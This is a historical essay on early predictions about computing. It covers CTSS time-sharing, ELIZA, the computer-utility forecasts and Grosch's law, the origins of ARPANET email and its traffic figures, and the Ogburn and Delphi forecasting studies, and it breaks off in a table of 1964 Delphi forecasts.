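The builders of CTSS expected interactive computing and remote debugging to have the largest effect, but Van Vleck wrote in 2011 that the ability to keep files on the computer's disk mattered more than either. Programmers had stored their work as card decks in their offices. Once it was on a shared disk, colleagues could use it, and people began to write tools that worked on one another's files.

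Corbató and his colleagues had planned for private files. In 1962 they reported taking great care to make each user independent of the others. In notes on the history of time-sharing, McCarthy (1972) claimed that his idea had included a file system on magnetic disks, though his 1959 memorandum does not mention one. Neither McCarthy nor Corbató's group seems to have written about sharing files before people did it.

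Electronic mail grew out of shared files. CTSS users had been leaving each other messages in common directories, in files with names like "TO TOM". Around the beginning of 1965, Louis Pouzin, Glenda Schroeder and Pat Crisman proposed a MAIL command in a staff note. By Van Vleck's later account, they wanted it mainly for housekeeping, such as telling users that the staff had recovered their lost files, or sending comments to whoever wrote a command. Van Vleck and Noel Morris wrote the program that summer. It added each message to a file in the recipient's directory, to be found at login. Users were soon writing to each other about anything they liked.

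*Email Innovation Timeline* (Feinler and Vittal, 2022) dates the first computer-based mail program to 6 August 1965 and the first computer chat service to 1963. It is uncertain which systems were first, and Van Vleck had heard that a machine in California also had a MAIL command in 1965. All these systems carried messages only between users of the same computer, and mail between computers came with the ARPANET.

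Van Vleck and Morris also let CTSS users send a line of text directly to another user's terminal. MIT's management school used such messages in a war game, in which teams traded information and formed alliances. Referees read the messages and could hold them back. Corbató and colleagues had anticipated this use. After describing how they had separated the users, they suggested that consoles working together would be useful for management games, war games and studies of group behaviour.

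### Passwords

In batch processing, a program had the machine to itself, so it had no one else's work to read. CTSS stored about 250 people's files on one disk, rationed their computer time and identified each person by password. In the early 1960s Allan Scherr, a doctoral student, wanted more time than he was allotted. He submitted a punched card to have the password file printed, collected the printout and used other people's accounts. He admitted this decades later.

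In 1966 an administrator was editing the password file while someone else edited the daily message to users. Because the editing program gave its temporary file the same name every time, the two files changed places, and everyone who logged in saw a list of all users' passwords. One user, Bill Mathews, stopped the leak by crashing the computer with an instruction that it could not interrupt. Van Vleck spent that Friday evening changing passwords. He says the accident led to the practice of storing passwords only in scrambled form, which lets the computer check a password without keeping a readable copy.

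In 1959 McCarthy considered whether one person's program might destroy another's. He suggested some protections and added that people had "an excessive tendency to worry about this point", since operators and faulty machines already ruined programs. He was thinking of accidents. A student who wanted other people's computer time posed a different kind of risk, which existed only because the machine had become valuable to many people at once.

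### Confiding in ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA on CTSS to study conversation between people and machines in ordinary English. Walden and Van Vleck cite it as a program that batch processing could not have supported, because a day could pass between remarks. ELIZA searches a typed sentence for a keyword, splits the sentence around it, swaps words such as "my" and "your", and puts the pieces into a ready-made reply. For example, a rule for "I am" can turn "I am unhappy" into a question about how long the person has been unhappy. ELIZA's best-known script imitated a psychotherapist who mostly repeats the patient's statements back, a role that requires almost no knowledge of the world.

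In his 1966 paper on ELIZA, Weizenbaum reported that some people were very hard to convince that the program was not human. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he wrote that his secretary, who had watched him build the program for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. When he suggested storing and examining everyone's conversations, people accused him of spying on their most intimate thoughts. These are anecdotes, and Weizenbaum was by then a severe critic of his own field. But the secretary's request is striking because she must have known that she was talking to a program.

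In 1966 the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and two colleagues drew a more hopeful conclusion from a similar program. They imagined that a time-shared computer could treat several hundred patients an hour. Weizenbaum had not intended his program to be a confidant, and he was appalled that a doctor would want one.

### The computer utility

In 1961 MIT marked its centenary with lectures on the future of computing. According to *Cybernetics, Time-Sharing, Human-Computer Symbiosis and Online Communities*, McCarthy spoke only because another speaker cancelled. He suggested that computing might one day become a public utility like the telephone system, and the basis of a major industry. In 1964 Martin Greenberger, who had proposed the lectures, wrote in the *Atlantic Monthly* that, barring unforeseen obstacles, an interactive computer service from an "information utility" might be as common by 2000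 as the telephone already was. Douglas Parkhill, a Canadian engineer, published a book on the subject, *The Challenge of the Computer Utility*, in 1966.

The economic argument for the utility rested on a rule that Herbert Grosch, an American computer scientist, had published in 1953. Grosch's law holds that the power $P$ of a computer rises with the square of its cost $C$:

$$P = kC^2$$

A machine that costs twice as much does four times the work, so each calculation costs half as much. Suppose 30 people have $3.5 million between them, the price of a 7094. If each spends a share of about $117,000 on a separate computer, each gets 1/900 of a 7094's power. If they buy one 7094 together, each gets a thirtieth of its power, which is 30 times as much for the same money. On this reasoning, computing should move to a few very large machines, much as electricity generation had moved to large power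 stations.

Studies in the 1960s found that the computers then on sale roughly fit Grosch's law, although sceptics suspected that IBM set its prices to match it. Small machines soon departed from it. In 1965 Digital Equipment Corporation began selling the PDP-8, a minicomputer, for $18,000, about 1/194 of the price of a 7094. By Grosch's law, it should have had about 1/38,000 of the power. A 7094 could add some 350,000 decimal fractions a second, so the PDP-8 should have managed about nine. It could do over 300,000 simple additions of short whole numbers a second. Even if adding two fractions took 300 of these steps, it could add about a thousand pairs a second, more than a hundred times the predicted figure. The PDP-8's tiny memory and the three years between the machines explain some of the gap, but hardly a factor of a hundred.

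Integrated circuits widened the gap, as did microprocessors, which from 1971 put a whole processor on one chip. A chip is expensive to design but cheap to copy, so the savings came from making millions of small processors rather than one large one. By 1977 Apple was selling a complete computer for about $1,300. Its owner did not have to pay for a telephone line to a distant machine or wait while 29 other people used that machine. In 1985 the researcher Phillip Ein-Dor concluded that Grosch's law still roughly held within a single class of machines, such as mainframes, but that a job was cheapest to do on the smallest class of computer able to do it.

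McCarthy still expected people to use large, shared computers. In a paper he gave at Bordeaux in 1970, McCarthy (1972) described a home terminal connected by telephone to a time-shared computer. People would use it to read newspapers, book flights, check other buyers' opinions of a product and publish their own writing without a publisher. He expected a suitable terminal to cost between $500 and $1,000 by 1975. He also thought that intrusive advertising would disappear because readers would have programs to screen it out. In footnotes added in 2000, he claimed "quite a few prophet points", with some justification, but acknowledged that he "did not anticipate the PC".

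People disagree about whether cloud computing has since proved the forecasters right. Amazon began renting out storage and processing power over the internet in 2006, and its customers pay for what they use, as they do for electricity. Many people now keep their documents on remote machines run by a few very large companies. Van Vleck sees the cloud as a return to the sharing that CTSS users discovered in the 1960s, and expects its designers to relearn some of the same lessons about security.

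However, people mostly use the cloud from a computer or telephone far more powerful than a 7094, not from a bare terminal. The data centres contain thousands of ordinary processors of the kind that made Grosch's law obsolete. They are cheap to run because many customers share the buildings, staff and spare capacity, which is a different economy of scale from the one Grosch's law describes. Governments have not generally regulated cloud companies as they did telephone companies. In 2000, Greenberger's date, about half of American adults used the internet, mostly from personal computers, whereas about four in five households had a telephone in 1964.

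The forecasters correctly predicted the service but were wrong about when and why it would come. A company that invested in large time-shared machines in 1966 because of the forecast would have lost customers to personal computers during the 1980s, and could not have waited until the service arrived in 2006.

### Licklider's working day

J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who studied hearing, published "Man-Computer Symbiosis" in March 1960 (reprinted in Digital Systems Research Center, *In Memoriam*, 1990). He had kept a record of his own work in 1957 and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think. He once spent hours converting six experimenters' results into comparable units, then saw what they meant in a few seconds. He wanted a computer to do the converting and plotting while a person set the goals and judged the results.

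He called time-sharing a prerequisite because a large computer was too fast and too expensive for one person. That reason no longer applied once small computers became cheap, but people still wanted a machine that would answer them at once. His forecast held up better after the personal computer arrived than the idea of a computer utility did, because he had based it on what a person needs rather than on the price of a processor.

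Licklider's dates were less accurate. In 1960 he reported that several organisations would gladly take on building a recogniser for 2,000 spoken words within five years. In 1976 a leading American research program recognised about 1,000. He also imagined a network of "thinking centers", combining libraries with shared computers, in 10 to 15 years. By 1975 the network existed, but the libraries were not on it. He doubted that a company president would use a computer except as a hobby, because he thought business moved slowly enough for presidents to rely on briefings.

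At the MIT lectures in 1961, Licklider went further than in his paper and predicted that the computer would "mediate and facilitate communication among human beings", a use that the system builders' own papers had left out. The next year he joined the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), where he funded much of the work on time-sharing, including Project MAC, the MIT laboratory that ran a second copy of CTSS.

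### Time-sharing and the five-step test

McCarthy's memorandum and Corbató's paper are mainly statements of purpose, with some forecasts. Both men wanted support for a difficult project, so they had reason to stress the hours programmers were already losing at the computer centre. An effect counts as important here if it was common by 1980 on shared computers well beyond MIT. Greenberger's forecast of a computer utility needs a later date because he was writing about the year 2000.

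| Effect | Early assessment | Who else foresaw it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster debugging | Main purpose in 1959 and 1962 | Strachey, for one programmer at a time | No miss |
| Saving of machine time | Promised in 1959 | Strachey, by another method | Wrong size: McCarthy underestimated the capacity needed |
| Shared files | Only private files, in 1962 | Apparently nobody in writing | Use not named |
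| Mail and chat | Linked consoles for games and teaching, in 1962 | Licklider in 1961, in general terms | Use not named, except for games |
| Theft of passwords and files | Damage by faulty programs, in 1959 | Not clear | Named as accident, ranked low |
| Computer utility | McCarthy 1961, Greenberger 1964, Parkhill 1966 | Many in the 1960s | Wrong timing, and for the wrong reason |

ELIZA does not belong in the table, because a few conversations at MIT did not amount to a common use by 1980. But Weizenbaum's own surprise is evidence that people's readiness to confide in a program was unanticipated in the full sense.

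McCarthy wrote in 1959 that the first computer designers had "completely underestimated the variety of uses to which computers would be put". He then made the same mistake on a smaller scale. People had been sending each other typed messages by teleprinter for decades, and Corbató could think of war games played between consoles, so ignorance does not explain the mistake well. The builders were trying to give each user the impression of being alone with the machine, but mail, shared files and stolen passwords all came from users sharing it.

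## The ARPANET and electronic mail, 1966 to 1990

In 1966 Robert Taylor, who held Licklider's old job as head of ARPA's computing branch, had three computer terminals in a room beside his Pentagon office. One connected to MIT, another to Berkeley and the third to a contractor in Santa Monica, California. Each had its own commands, and he could not send what he typed on one to another. Every laboratory that ARPA supported wanted its own large computer. Taylor obtained money for a network to connect the existing machines and recruited Larry Roberts from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to build it.

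Roberts had met the same problem as a programmer. He had worked on the TX-2, the only computer of its kind. As a result, he said, "everything I did was useless to the rest of the world" (quoted in Hardy, 1996, *The Evolution of ARPANET email*).

Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN) set out the official aims in *A History of the ARPANET* (1981), which updates the completion report it wrote with ARPA in 1978. ARPA wanted to learn how to connect computers of different makes, and to make its researchers more productive through resource sharing. Both people and programs were to use programs on other machines without anyone having to alter them. Roberts and a colleague, Thomas Marill, had given an example in 1966, in which a program that has to analyse a sentence sends it to a grammar program on a distant computer and continues with the result.

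### The nuclear-attack story

In the early 1960s, Paul Baran led a study at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the air force. He wanted a military network that would keep working after an attack had destroyed many of its stations. He proposed to cut messages into blocks of up to 1,024 bits and to let each station pass them on by whatever route remained. RAND published his reports in 1964, but nobody built the network. Many popular accounts confuse his study with the ARPANET and wrongly say that the Defense Department built the ARPANET to survive a nuclear war.

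Roberts read the reports only in 1967, when his own planning was well under way, and took from them a starting point for routing. He wrote *The ARPANET & Computer Networks* (Roberts, 1995) about ten years before its printed date, and in it he calls their influence on the development of the technique "mainly supportive". He had his own credit to protect, but the layout of the network supports his account. In Baran's simulations, a network needed about three links per station to stay connected under heavy attack. BBN's figures for September 1973 imply that the ARPANET had 40 switching computers and about 44 lines between them, or 1.1 lines per computer. Most sites had only two lines, and cutting both would have isolated the site.

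Stephen Lukasik, ARPA's director in the early 1970s, disagreed, writing in 2011 that the agency had built the network to improve military command and the control of nuclear forces. That may well be why he approved the budgets, but he was writing some forty years later, and the programme's stated objectives mention military training and duplicated software, not surviving a nuclear attack.

### Packets and interface processors

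In 1965 Donald Davies, at Britain's National Physical Laboratory, arrived at much the same technique as Baran, but for a civilian purpose. He was concerned that a telephone call reserves a line from start to finish, although a person at a terminal spends most of that time thinking and leaves the line idle. Roberts and Marill confirmed in 1966 that telephone calls suited computers poorly, when they connected the TX-2 to the Santa Monica computer by an ordinary call. Each machine could run programs on the other, but the calls were too slow and unreliable for regular use.

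Davies proposed sending data in short blocks, which he called packets. Each packet carries the address of its destination, and packets from many people take turns on the same lines. This method, packet switching, also speeds up long messages. A switching computer has to receive the whole of a block before it can send the block on. If a message consists of $p$ packets of $L$ bits and has to cross $h$ lines, each carrying $C$ bits a second, it takes about

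$$T = (p + h - 1)\,\frac{L}{C}$$

when no other traffic is in the way, because later packets cross the first line while earlier ones are crossing the next. The ARPANET's packets held about 1,000 bits and its lines carried 50,000 bits a second, so a packet needed a fiftieth of a second for each line. A message of eight packets could cross five lines in about a quarter of a second. As a single block, it would have taken 0.8 seconds.

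At first, ARPA's planners expected the laboratories' own computers, the hosts, to do this work. At a 1967 meeting in Michigan, Wesley Clark of Washington University suggested putting a small computer between each host and the telephone line. The extra machines cost money, but each laboratory then had to write software for only one kind of connection, and engineers could improve the network without touching the hosts. BBN called the small computers Interface Message Processors, or IMPs. Each IMP kept a table of the line that seemed quickest to each destination and updated it with reports from neighbouring IMPs. BBN installed the first at the University of California, Los Angeles, in late 1969, and three more by December.

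Communications engineers had told Roberts that the IMPs would run out of storage and the network would collapse. Once it worked, they said that it could never pay for itself without a government subsidy. In 1974 Roberts compared the costs. Packet switching uses more computing than a telephone circuit but much less line capacity, and because the price of computing was falling faster than the price of lines, packet switching had become the cheaper method in about 1969. Roberts admits that anyone could have made this calculation in the mid-1960s by asking the right question, but he built the network before making it himself.

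### Terminals first

Roberts expected most of the traffic to pass between programs, but early users mostly wanted to use a terminal to work on somebody else's computer. In *Early Surprises*, he recalls that distributed computing, in which several machines share a task, was "a future concept in a lot of respects". Users also found that if two computers at their site shared an IMP, they could switch a terminal between them with a single command. Traffic within sites soon equalled 20 to 40% of the traffic between sites.

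BBN responded with an IMP that accepted up to 63 terminals directly, so a site no longer needed its own host. The first one joined the network in August 1971. By January 1973, 15 of the 35 sites had one.

Programs did call programs at other sites, but Bolt Beranek and Newman concede that this use grew more slowly than the others. Part of the difficulty was finding out which programs were available. ARPA paid the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) to keep an online catalogue of every site's programs, but the staff found it almost impossible to keep up to date. Researchers who wanted details generally had to ask the people at the site, which gave them another reason to write to each other.

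### Network mail

Ray Tomlinson, a programmer at BBN, sent the first mail between computers on the ARPANET in 1971. He already had two programs to work with. SNDMSG, which worked much like MAIL on MIT's time-sharing system, sent mail between users of the same computer, and the experimental CPYNET copied files across the network. He combined them so that SNDMSG could add a message to a user's mail file on another computer, and he chose the @ sign to separate the user's name from the computer's. He sent the first message to himself and later could not recall its text, which may have been a row of letters from the keyboard. In the next message, he told other users how to address mail.

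Nobody had asked Tomlinson for the program, which he called "a natural extension" of what people did on one machine. Dan Lynch, who later worked on the internet, gave a second-hand account of its origin that is consistent with the software. According to Lynch, Tomlinson and his colleague Dan Murphy shared a computer in twelve-hour shifts and left each other notes on its disk. When they connected the machine to the network, they made it possible to send the notes over it too.

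Better programs for reading mail soon followed. According to Technics History, John Vittal's MSG of 1975 let a user reply with one command, without retyping the address and title. Lukasik probably did as much for mail as any programmer. By the autumn of 1973, he had most of ARPA's office directors and programme managers using it, which gave contractors who depended on ARPA's funding a reason to use it too.

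BBN attributed the success of electronic mail to the shortcomings of letters and telephone calls. A letter took days, and busy people were rarely at their desks when the telephone rang. Reaching ten of them by telephone in a short time was practically impossible, whereas a network message reached all ten at once and each could read it when they wanted.

### Did anyone expect mail?

Hardy says that mail "never factored into early ARPANET plans" and was completely unanticipated. He has good evidence that the official papers left it out. Licklider's 1963 memorandum to the "Intergalactic Computer Network", his name for the researchers ARPA supported, gives many examples of sharing programs and none of people writing to each other. Roberts's programme plan of June 1968, which secured the ARPANET's funding, was also about sharing computers.

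But Roberts had written about mail the year before, in the plan for the network that he presented at a conference in Gatlinburg, Tennessee, in October 1967. Shoch (2023) quotes the relevant sentences in *Internet-history Digest, Vol 45, Issue 38*. Roberts said that people had usually built computer networks for "either load sharing or interpersonal message handling". He described a message service, which could also serve for teaching and conferences, but said it was "not an important motivation for a network of scientific computers". He thought it more important to share data and programs and to use distant machines.

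The sentence contradicts both Hardy and Roberts's later version. In his retrospective, Roberts lists a "mailbox service" second among the five reasons given in 1967 and leaves out the qualification. A historian with only the retrospective would conclude that Roberts had predicted the network's most popular use.

Roberts also reportedly acted on the idea. In December 1969 a group of researchers showed him their first rules for exchanging data between hosts. According to BBN, he was unhappy because the rules would not support electronic mail, and he told the group to "go back and get it right". If he sent back months of work for that reason, he presumably thought mail was important. However, BBN wrote its account about nine years later, when mail was well known to be popular. *The ARPA Network*, which Roberts published with Barry Wessler in 1971, still put hardware sharing first, and it uses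 the words "message service" for messages that computers send each other.

Taylor is the other candidate. In April 1968, while he still ran the office that funded the network, he and Licklider published "The Computer as a Communication Device" (reprinted by Digital Systems Research Center). They opened it by predicting that in a few years people would "communicate more effectively through a machine than face to face". They had just attended a project meeting where about 20 people sat around a square of tables with six screens in the middle. Each speaker's outline appeared on the screens, anyone could move a pointer with a mouse, and a speaker could call up the files behind a claim. Taylor and Licklider thought the group had done a week's work in two days.

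Unlike Roberts, Licklider and Taylor put communication first, but they had something more ambitious in mind than mail. They defined communication as "cooperative modeling", in which people build and correct a shared picture of a problem. They said many engineers wanted computers to store and forward messages, a use that was "not the one we have in mind". They even expected people to stop sending letters, though mainly because each person would link their computer files to those of the others concerned. Dave Crocker, who worked on early mail standards, finds no explicit concept of messages between people in the article, but argues that anyone who took its demands seriously would have arrived at one.

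In an interview about thirty years later, Taylor said his three terminals had annoyed him because he could not use the terminal for one site to talk to people at another. If he thought so in 1966, the network's sponsor wanted it for conversation from the start. But he said this long after electronic mail had become widespread, so it cannot count as an early assessment.

By the summer of 1971, others on the network were working on the problem. In July Richard Watson of SRI circulated a proposal for a "mail box protocol", which would have sent documents to a printer at the receiving site. Tomlinson's program was simpler and needed no printer.

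So Hardy is right about the official plans but wrong to call mail completely unanticipated. The network's designer described mail in public and ranked it below the network's other uses.

### Three-quarters of what?

The usual evidence of mail's success is that it soon made up 75% of the ARPANET's traffic. A widely copied internet timeline attributes the figure to an ARPA study of 1973. Lukasik said he commissioned the study from MITRE, a research organisation that works for the government, but dated it to 1974. Gizmodo's *In the 1970s, Email Was Special* repeats his account and says the figure was a share of packets.

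Historians who looked for the MITRE study in 2020 could not find it. Hardy's thesis doesn't mention the figure, and neither does a 1978 article by Licklider and Albert Vezza, although they praised network mail at length and would have had good reason to use it. Lukasik was in a position to know and may have remembered correctly, but without the study nobody can say what MITRE counted.

Robert Kahn, who helped design the network at BBN and later moved to ARPA, made a more careful claim in *Early Surprises*. He calls mail the dominant traffic by the number of actions people took, but says other activities "probably transmitted more bits".

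The choice of unit can change the ranking completely. Suppose a network carries 600 mail messages of 1,500 characters each, 100 terminal sessions and 50 files of a million bits each in one day. A full packet holds 1,000 bits, and a character takes 8, so each message fills 12 packets and each file fills 1,000. In each terminal session, the user types 500 characters. Each character travels in its own packet, and the distant computer sends it back in another so that it appears on the user's paper or screen. The computer also sends 100 full packets of results.

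| | Actions | Packets | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail | 600 (80%) | 7,200 (4%) | 7.2 million (11%) |
| Terminal sessions | 100 (13%) | 110,000 (66%) | 10.8 million (16%) |
| Files | 50 (7%) | 50,000 (30%) | 50 million (74%) |

In this example, mail accounts for the most actions, terminal sessions for the most packets, and file transfers for the most bits. The numbers are invented, but many hosts did send typed characters back one at a time, so it would be surprising if mail alone had made up three-quarters of the packets.

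It could have done so under a broader definition of mail. Many people had no computer at their site and used a terminal to read their mail on a distant one. If 90 of the 100 sessions in the example were spent reading and writing mail, counting them as mail would raise its share of packets from 4% to 64%. The 75% may therefore be a fair estimate of how much people used the network for mail, but a poor one of mail's share of the traffic.

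### What went to plan

The surprise about mail has overshadowed how much ARPA got right. The first four sites joined the network roughly on schedule, and costs in the first two years were close to the estimate. In 1967 Roberts had planned for 35 computers at 16 sites, exchanging 500,000 packets a day. Traffic passed that level during 1972. By January 1973 the network had 38 host computers at more than twice the planned number of sites, and carried about a million packets a day. Traffic per computer was slightly less than double what he had planned for.

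Roberts's next traffic forecast was much less accurate. Early in 1973 he noticed that traffic was growing tenfold every ten months and predicted that the network would run out of capacity in nine months. At that rate, traffic would have grown from a million packets a day in January 1973 to about 50 million by June 1974, but it reached only 3.1 million. Growth had slowed to a doubling every 20 months. BBN suggested that the popular hosts had filled up, so new users could not get service and stopped trying. Roberts had extrapolated from the network's traffic without considering the capacity of the host computers.

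Resource sharing also saved money. In 1973 Roberts asked ARPA's researchers what computers they would need if the network did not exist, and worked out a reasonable alternative for each. He estimated that separate computing would have cost three times as much. Some projects had no machine of their own and rented time elsewhere, while others used the ILLIAC IV, an experimental supercomputer, from across the country. Sites in different time zones were busy at different hours, so together they needed fewer machines. Roberts was judging his own project, and the costs of separate computing were hypothetical, but the saving would have been large even if he had overstated it by half.

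By the mid-1980s Roberts did all his own computing on microcomputers and wrote that he could save nothing by using distant machines for their processing power. He thought this saving was by then mainly historical, except for supercomputers. Cheap small computers had removed the main economic reason for the network, as they had for the computer utility, but people kept using the network for mail.

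### The forecast of 1978

Kahn (1972), in *Resource Sharing Computer Communication Networks*, thought it too early to predict accurately how computers and communications would develop together. Within four years, two BBN programmers wrote that message services had "enormous potential" in every part of society. The completion report called mail the "largest single surprise" of the programme and predicted that its techniques would "sweep the country" and change how people communicated in government and business, though not overnight, because people first needed terminals.

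The forecast was right, including the reason for delay. By 1990 mail was routine in universities and many large companies, but most American households had no way to receive it. The report gave no date, so the slow start doesn't count against it. The forecast wasn't especially daring, since BBN had watched thousands of people adopt mail over several years, and it sold networks. BBN also thought the ARPANET's largest effect might be the change in how distant researchers worked together, a judgement much closer to Licklider and Taylor's article than to the programme plan.

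By then ARPA was working on the network's successor. In 1973 Kahn and Vinton Cerf of Stanford began to design a set of rules, TCP, for sending data from one network to another. The ARPANET switched to these rules in January 1983 and so became one of the networks that made up the internet. The Defense Department closed the ARPANET in 1990.

### Auditors, junk mail and break-ins

The first complaint about electronic mail came from Defense Department auditors. Lukasik recalled that they "slapped our wrist" for constructing a communication system, which was the job of the Defense Communications Agency. ARPA had permission for an experiment in sharing computers, and its researchers had turned it into a mail system. The Defense Communications Agency took over the network in 1975 and restricted it to government business.

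Users had been breaking such rules for years. In September 1973 Leonard Kleinrock, whose laboratory in Los Angeles measured the network's performance, came home from a conference in Britain without his electric razor. He found Roberts on the network and asked him to have someone bring it back. Katie Hafner writes, in a history of the ARPANET quoted by Gizmodo, that he felt he was "stretching the Net". She also reports a rumour that people had arranged a drug deal or two over the network.

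In May 1978 Gary Thuerk, a marketing manager at Digital Equipment Corporation, sent an advertisement for new computers to several hundred ARPANET users in the western United States. The network's managers called it a flagrant violation, and many recipients complained. It is often described as the first junk mail on a network. Jon Postel, one of the network's main rule-writers, had foreseen the problem in a November 1975 note called "On the Junk Mail Problem". He pointed out that a host had no way to refuse messages from another host that was faulty or merely annoying.

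There were also early warnings about security. In April 1967, six months before Roberts presented his plan, Willis Ware of RAND told a conference that computers shared over communication lines were open to spying and tampering at many points. In December 1973 Bob Metcalfe, who had worked on the network at MIT and Xerox, circulated a list of security problems that had already appeared. People chose passwords that were easy to guess, such as their own first names. Anyone who knew the telephone number of one of BBN's terminal-handling machines could get onto the network without identifying himself. Somebody had deliberately crashed two large hosts, and two high school students in Los Angeles had obtained the controlling password of another.

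The designers knew the network lacked complicated access controls, and BBN counted this among the reasons for the project's success, because it left the engineers free to concentrate on making the network work. This is an example of Merton's immediacy of interest. The decision was probably sensible for the first few years, when most users knew each other, but it was hard to reverse. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from machine to machine across the internet. It disabled thousands of computers, perhaps a tenth of those connected, though that figure was a guess. One way it got in was through a testing feature that programmers had left in Sendmail, a mail delivery program.

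### The ARPANET and the five-step test

This section takes Roberts's paper of October 1967 as the early assessment to judge, because it gives reasons for the network and ranks them. Roberts needed the help of the computer scientists he was addressing, and many of them were reluctant to let strangers use their machines, so he had good reason to stress what they would gain in programs and data. An effect counts as important here if by 1990 it was common on networks well beyond ARPA's own contractors, measured by how many people used it or suffered from it, not by its share of traffic.

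| Effect | Early assessment | Who else foresaw it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a distant computer from a terminal | A main reason in 1967 | Licklider | No miss, though Roberts expected programs to dominate |
| Programs using programs elsewhere | A main reason in 1966 and 1967 | Licklider | Wrong timing: slow in the 1970s, common on local networks by 1990 |
| Mail | "Not an important motivation" in 1967 | Licklider and Taylor, in general terms; Watson in July 1971 | Named but ranked low |
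| Junk mail | Not named | Postel in 1975 | Effect not named |
| Break-ins | Not named | Ware in 1967, Metcalfe in 1973 | Effect not named, though an outsider had warned of it |

Nothing in the table was unanticipated by everyone. Junk mail comes closest, since no warning seems to survive from before the network ran.

Roberts underestimated electronic mail even though he knew that other networks carried messages between people. MIT's time-sharing users had been writing to each other for two years, and he had discussed networks with Fernando Corbató, who built their system. He seems to have assumed that scientists would want a network for the same things they wanted a computer for, which in Merton's terms is error rather than ignorance.

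His one defence is that he said only that mail was not an important reason to build a network. He did not say that few people would use it. In 1967 hardly anyone would have leased lines across the country and put a minicomputer at every laboratory so that a few hundred researchers, who already had telephones, could write to each other. ARPA paid for the network to save money on computers, and mail then cost almost nothing to add.

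## Organised attempts to foresee effects, 1937 to 1995

Percy Spencer, John McCarthy and Larry Roberts made their predictions in passing, while they were trying to get something built. The American sociologist William Ogburn had forecasting as his whole task. In the 1930s he led a government subcommittee that studied what new inventions would do to the country, and its report, *Technological trends and national policy, including the social implications of new inventions* (1937), came out in June 1937. It ran to 450,000 words. President Roosevelt took it with him on a weekend cruise down the Potomac, according to Time's *Whither Technology?*

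### Ogburn's thirty years' notice

Ogburn believed that an invention takes about 30 years, on average, to change society. It begins as a crude model, engineers develop it, and people slowly take it up before its wider effects appear. A government that wanted to prepare for the 1950s and 1960s could therefore look for inventions that already worked but that few people used, and ask specialists what would follow if they spread, instead of guessing at unknown machines.

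The subcommittee picked out 13 inventions to watch: the mechanical cotton picker, air conditioning, plastics, the photoelectric cell, artificial fibres, synthetic rubber, prefabricated houses, television, facsimile transmission, the car trailer, petrol made from coal, aircraft that climb steeply, and crops grown in trays of liquid. The list was a good guide to America thirty years later, in 1967, when television, plastics, artificial fibres, synthetic rubber and air conditioning were ordinary. But facsimile machines did not reach most offices until the 1980s, and hardly any American cars ran on petrol made from coal.

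Ogburn also tried to predict social effects, which is harder. He warned that the mechanical cotton picker could leave many Southern farm workers unemployed, with especially severe effects on Black families, and could change Southern politics. Almost all American cotton was still picked by hand in 1937, and almost none by 1970. About five million Black Americans left the South between 1940 and 1970. Ogburn correctly identified the machine and the people it would affect, but historians disagree about how many of the migrants it displaced, because many had left for wartime factory jobs before it was common.

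The report left out nuclear energy and radar, along with antibiotics, jet aircraft and electronic computers. The omission of nuclear energy is excusable, because nobody discovered the fission of uranium until eighteen months later and the British Admiralty was keeping Leo Szilard's patent on the chain reaction secret.

Radar was different because the government that published the report already had it. In May 1937 army engineers demonstrated a set to Harry Woodring, the Secretary of War, who sat on the National Resources Committee, to which Ogburn's subcommittee reported. Radar was secret, but work on timing radio echoes from the ionosphere had been in print for twelve years. S. C. Gilfillan, who contributed to the report, came close to predicting radar by a different method. He argued that a forecaster should predict what job will be done rather than which device will do it. Because inventors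 were working on about two dozen ways for aircraft to cope with fog, he was confident that one would succeed.

### How the Delphi method works

Committee members tend to defer to whoever is most senior or talks best. Around 1950, researchers at the RAND Corporation began developing a way to consult experts without letting them meet, and named it Delphi after the Greek oracle. In an early secret exercise, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a given amount. Their answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 at first and from 167 to 360 at the end.

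Gordon and Helmer (1964) used the method to forecast the next fifty years in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*. Theodore Gordon was an engineer who advised RAND, and Olaf Helmer was a mathematician on its staff. They approached about 150 people, of whom 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Half of the 82 worked for RAND or advised it. The others included the writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke. They divided the participants into six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each panel received four questionnaires, about two months apart.

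In the first round, members of the science panel listed 49 inventions that seemed urgently needed and possible within fifty years. In the second, each member divided 100 points of probability for each item among a series of future periods. Gordon and Helmer used the answers to find the year by which each member gave the item an even chance. They then took the median of these years and the quartiles, which enclose the middle half. The median for reliable weather forecasts was 1975, with quartiles of 1972 and 1988. In the third round, members learned the group's estimates, and anyone who differed strongly had to give a reason. In the fourth, they read these reasons, without names, and could change their dates.

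The panel's opinions converged, and the gap between the quartiles typically shrank to about five-eighths of its original width. Gordon and Helmer also found that the gap was, on average, as long as the time until the event was expected. For an event expected in $x$ years, the middle half of the panel's estimates ranged from about $\tfrac{2}{3}x$ to $\tfrac{5}{3}x$ years ahead, so an event expected in 2000 had quartiles of about 1988 and 2024.

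Some of the agreement came from changes to the questions. The automation panel first considered when computers would become the most significant intelligence on earth, and at least a quarter of its members answered "never". Gordon and Helmer changed the question to when a machine would understand standard IQ tests and score above 150. The median answer was 1995, with quartiles of 1985 and 2025. They then explained that "understand" meant only answering printed questions in English, perhaps with diagrams. This machine was much more modest than the one in the first question. The median moved to 1990, and the quartiles narrowed to 1984 and 2000.

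The panels' membership also changed between questionnaires, which accounted for part of the shift in opinion. Depending on the panel, 36% to 53% of participants answered only one of the four. Gordon and Helmer acknowledged the problem and suggested some form of contract with participants to limit turnover.

### Seven forecasts and their outcomes

Gordon and Helmer's charts list events in order of median date, so where a chart gives no date for an event, the neighbouring events narrow it to within a few years.

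| Forecast of 1964 | Median date | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shops linked to banks to check credit and record sales | 1974–79 | Electronic card authorisation from 1973; terminals common in shops in the 1980s | About right |
| Central data store that many people can search | 1975–83 | Dialog, a commercial search service, opened in 1972 | About right, for specialists |
| Automatic translation with correct grammar | 1974–79 | Fluent translation only in the 2010s | Wrong timing |
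| Office automation displaces 25% of the work force | 1974–79 | The number of American office workers rose | Effect that never came |
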